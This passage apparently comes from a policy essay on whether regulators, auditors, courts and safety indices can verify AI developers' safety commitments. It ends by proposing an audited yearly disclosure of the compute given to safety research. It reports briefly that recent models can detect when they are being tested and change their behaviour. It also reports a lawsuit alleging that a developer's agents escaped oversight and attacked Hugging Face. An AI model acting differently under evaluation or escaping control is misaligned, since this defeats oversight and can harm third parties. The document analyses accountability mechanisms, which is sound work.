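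| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | Index, overall | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |

The existential safety domain comes closest to grading research agendas, since it covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI and its published safety research. A D+ in this domain could mean that the experts thought the company's plan was poor or that they thought the company was neglecting it. Companies also earn credit in the index for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly because it disagrees with the institute.

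The main objection to both exercises is that they largely score documents. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company with good practices but terse documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Outsiders could catch this because xAI had promised to publish the results, but they could not have caught it skipping a private test in the same way.

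The objection applies less to the index, which also covers incidents, lobbying and how models perform on tests. But the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much compute a company gives its own safety researchers.

### People with access inside the company

Altman and Amodei have both promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Only Anthropic's plans clearly cover how the company allocates its chips, because outside organisations would monitor the measurements behind its 6 per cent estimate.

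An evaluator inside a company can read internal messages, question staff and compare what the company says with its logs. This access can reveal real faults. METR's October 2026 review, for example, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But the companies made these promises voluntarily, and without a law or a binding contract they can decide whom to admit, what to show them and when to end the arrangement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks who will choose the watchdogs, since both companies were calling for outside checks while building private oversight systems. Evaluators' financial ties to the companies also matter, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about these and other ties in its survey.

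Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even an auditor with full access to a model's weights and training logs can't be sure how it will act. This hardly affects checks on resources, because although a company may mislabel a project, its record of which team used which chips doesn't change when an auditor reads it.

OpenAI's directors have more authority than any evaluator. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when OpenAI restructured in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice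 and met no resistance. But its members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work, so they may have nobody to examine compute figures even if they can demand them.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made safety frameworks mandatory for some developers. Its main duties apply to a developer that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most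 of these subjects, so a developer can meet the law's requirements with a weak framework.

The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines using the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

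A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu points out that the legislature did not define a material modification and that a justification need not list what changed. A company could say it updated its testing to reflect current science without mentioning that it had dropped a promise. Zhu wants developers to be required to list their changes as well as justify them.

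SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For developers above the revenue limit, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement would not qualify.

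Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

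The Act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list, so these provisions would not obviously have protected Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR.

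*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify what the companies claim. The paper argues that California still needs to get better at assessing these claims. The state may struggle to find independent experts, because one of Ziosi's dozen co-authors has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

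### Which document the law binds

The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI left some of its best promises out of the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a halt to further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, a commitment to outside evaluations, and rules for models used only inside the company. By the coalition's account, the Frontier Governance Framework omits the halt and applies largely to models that OpenAI releases. On outside evaluation, OpenAI writes there that it "may solicit and obtain input". If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break the stricter Preparedness Framework without a penalty for non-compliance. It could still face a penalty for a misleading statement if it falsely claimed to be following the stricter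 framework.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the company lists the changes across the framework's four versions up to July 2026 but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list. Anthropic's research goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not the compliance framework, so SB 53's duty to comply probably doesn't cover them.

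There has been little public enforcement of SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. On its first page, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which predate SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General's office may have used the older laws partly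 because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

The lawsuit may reveal more than either framework. The Attorney General had already subpoenaed OpenAI, as announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, which no outside grader can do. But this investigation concerns the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, so the state has no obvious reason to ask how many chips the alignment researchers received in 2024.

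### Europe, consumers and shareholders

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. According to Zhu and to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must maintain a safety framework that meets specified criteria and send it and every update to the EU's AI Office. They do not have to list each change.

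The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation. But the Code is about managing the risks of a company's models, so a developer could satisfy it while dropping a long-term project on superintelligence, provided its framework did not depend on that project.

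The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't mean to.

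This standard applies much more readily to a claim that a chatbot is safe for children than to a promise to study superintelligence, because few subscribers choose a chatbot based on its maker's alignment budget. Job applicants may care about that budget, but they are not consumers buying a product. The documents the FTC collects could still include evidence about a research agenda, though the FTC does not have to publish them.

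Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense.

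Buyers can recover only financial losses, however, measured from the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Suppose shares sold for $100 in the offering and fell to $70 after investors learned a safety claim was false. Buyers could claim up to $30 a share, less any part of the fall the company proved had other causes. If the shares never fell below $100, buyers could claim nothing, even if the statement was false.

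In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Investors would therefore struggle to sue over a company's stated belief that its safety research is among the best in the industry, but would have a clearer case if it gave a false figure for how much compute that research received. OpenAI has no prospectus to check yet, although Not For Private Gain cites reports that the company plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

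### Which checks reach a research agenda

| Check | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues' scores | The wording of frameworks |
| AI Safety Index | Frameworks, published research and public conduct |
| Evaluators inside a company | Whatever the company shows them, possibly including research budgets |
| SB 53 | A company's legally required framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk |
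| EU Code of Practice | The framework a company gives to the AI Office |
| FTC inquiry | Misleading claims that matter to consumers |
| Prospectus liability | False or misleading facts that matter to investors |

Most of these would not cover OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, which was not part of a framework, a product advertisement or a prospectus. It was also a promise, and breaking a promise does not prove that it was false when the company made it. A prosecutor or plaintiff would need evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep it.

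A statement about present conduct is easier to test. In 2024, before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI told the senators that it continued to uphold the pledge. If a developer gave the same answer today, the Attorney General could argue that it was a statement about managing catastrophic risk and compare it with internal records. The company might reply that research on future superintelligence is unrelated to the risk from its current models, and no court has decided the question.

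### A disclosure that would settle the resource question

Whether a company gave its agenda the promised resources is a question of fact that a fairly short annual statement could answer. The statement would need to give the safety compute share, under a fixed definition, for a stated period, with an independent check. With invented numbers, it might contain the following:

- The company used 100 million standard chip-hours in 2027, after adjusting for the lower speed of older chips.
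- Research and development took 65 million of them.
- Projects on the published safety agenda took 4 million, which is 4 per cent of all compute and about 6 per cent of research compute.
- Misuse filters, monitoring and tests before release took another 9 million.
- Safety researchers received 80 per cent of the compute they asked for, and other researchers received 85 per cent.

The speed adjustment and the two denominators would remove the ambiguities that make OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures hard to compare. Filters and monitoring are listed separately because a company needs them to sell its current products safely, even if it has abandoned its research agenda.

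Auditors can use the figures for requests to test the defence that safety research needs few chips. The defence is plausible if safety researchers asked for little and got nearly all of it. If they received 20 per cent of what they asked for while everyone else received 85 per cent, the company was giving them low priority. Researchers could inflate their requests, or stop making them after too many refusals, so an auditor should also interview some of them.

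The company would publish its definition before the year began and categorize each project before it started. Work that serves both safety and products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would go on a separate line. A company that changed its definition would report figures under both definitions for at least a year. The statement would cover the whole year and give results by quarter, because an annual total can hide a rush of spending in December.

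To check the figure independently, an auditor would need the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and bills from cloud providers to confirm the total. The auditor could then inspect a random sample of jobs labelled as safety research, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If 30 of 200 sampled jobs turned out to be product work, about 15 per cent of the category's compute would be mislabelled, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. A reported safety share of 6 per cent would then be corrected to about 5.1 per cent, and the true share would probably be between 4.8 and 5.4 per cent. The company should not be able to dismiss the auditor for reporting such a result.

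If developers object that competitors could learn from their compute totals, they could show the totals only to the auditor and publish the percentages. A company that pledged a fixed amount of compute would convert it into chip-hours at the start and report each quarter what fraction it had delivered. If OpenAI had done this from July 2023, its researchers and the public would have known within months which reading of the pledge it intended and whether it was on schedule.

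OpenAI could make such a statement in the annual report on progress towards its mission, which its agreement with the attorneys general requires it to publish. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include specific numbers for the money, staff and technology it gives its safety committee, so that outsiders can track them over time. OpenAI could also report its compute for safety research there. The Attorney General, the FTC and, after a share sale, investors would then have a statement of fact to compare with the company's logs.
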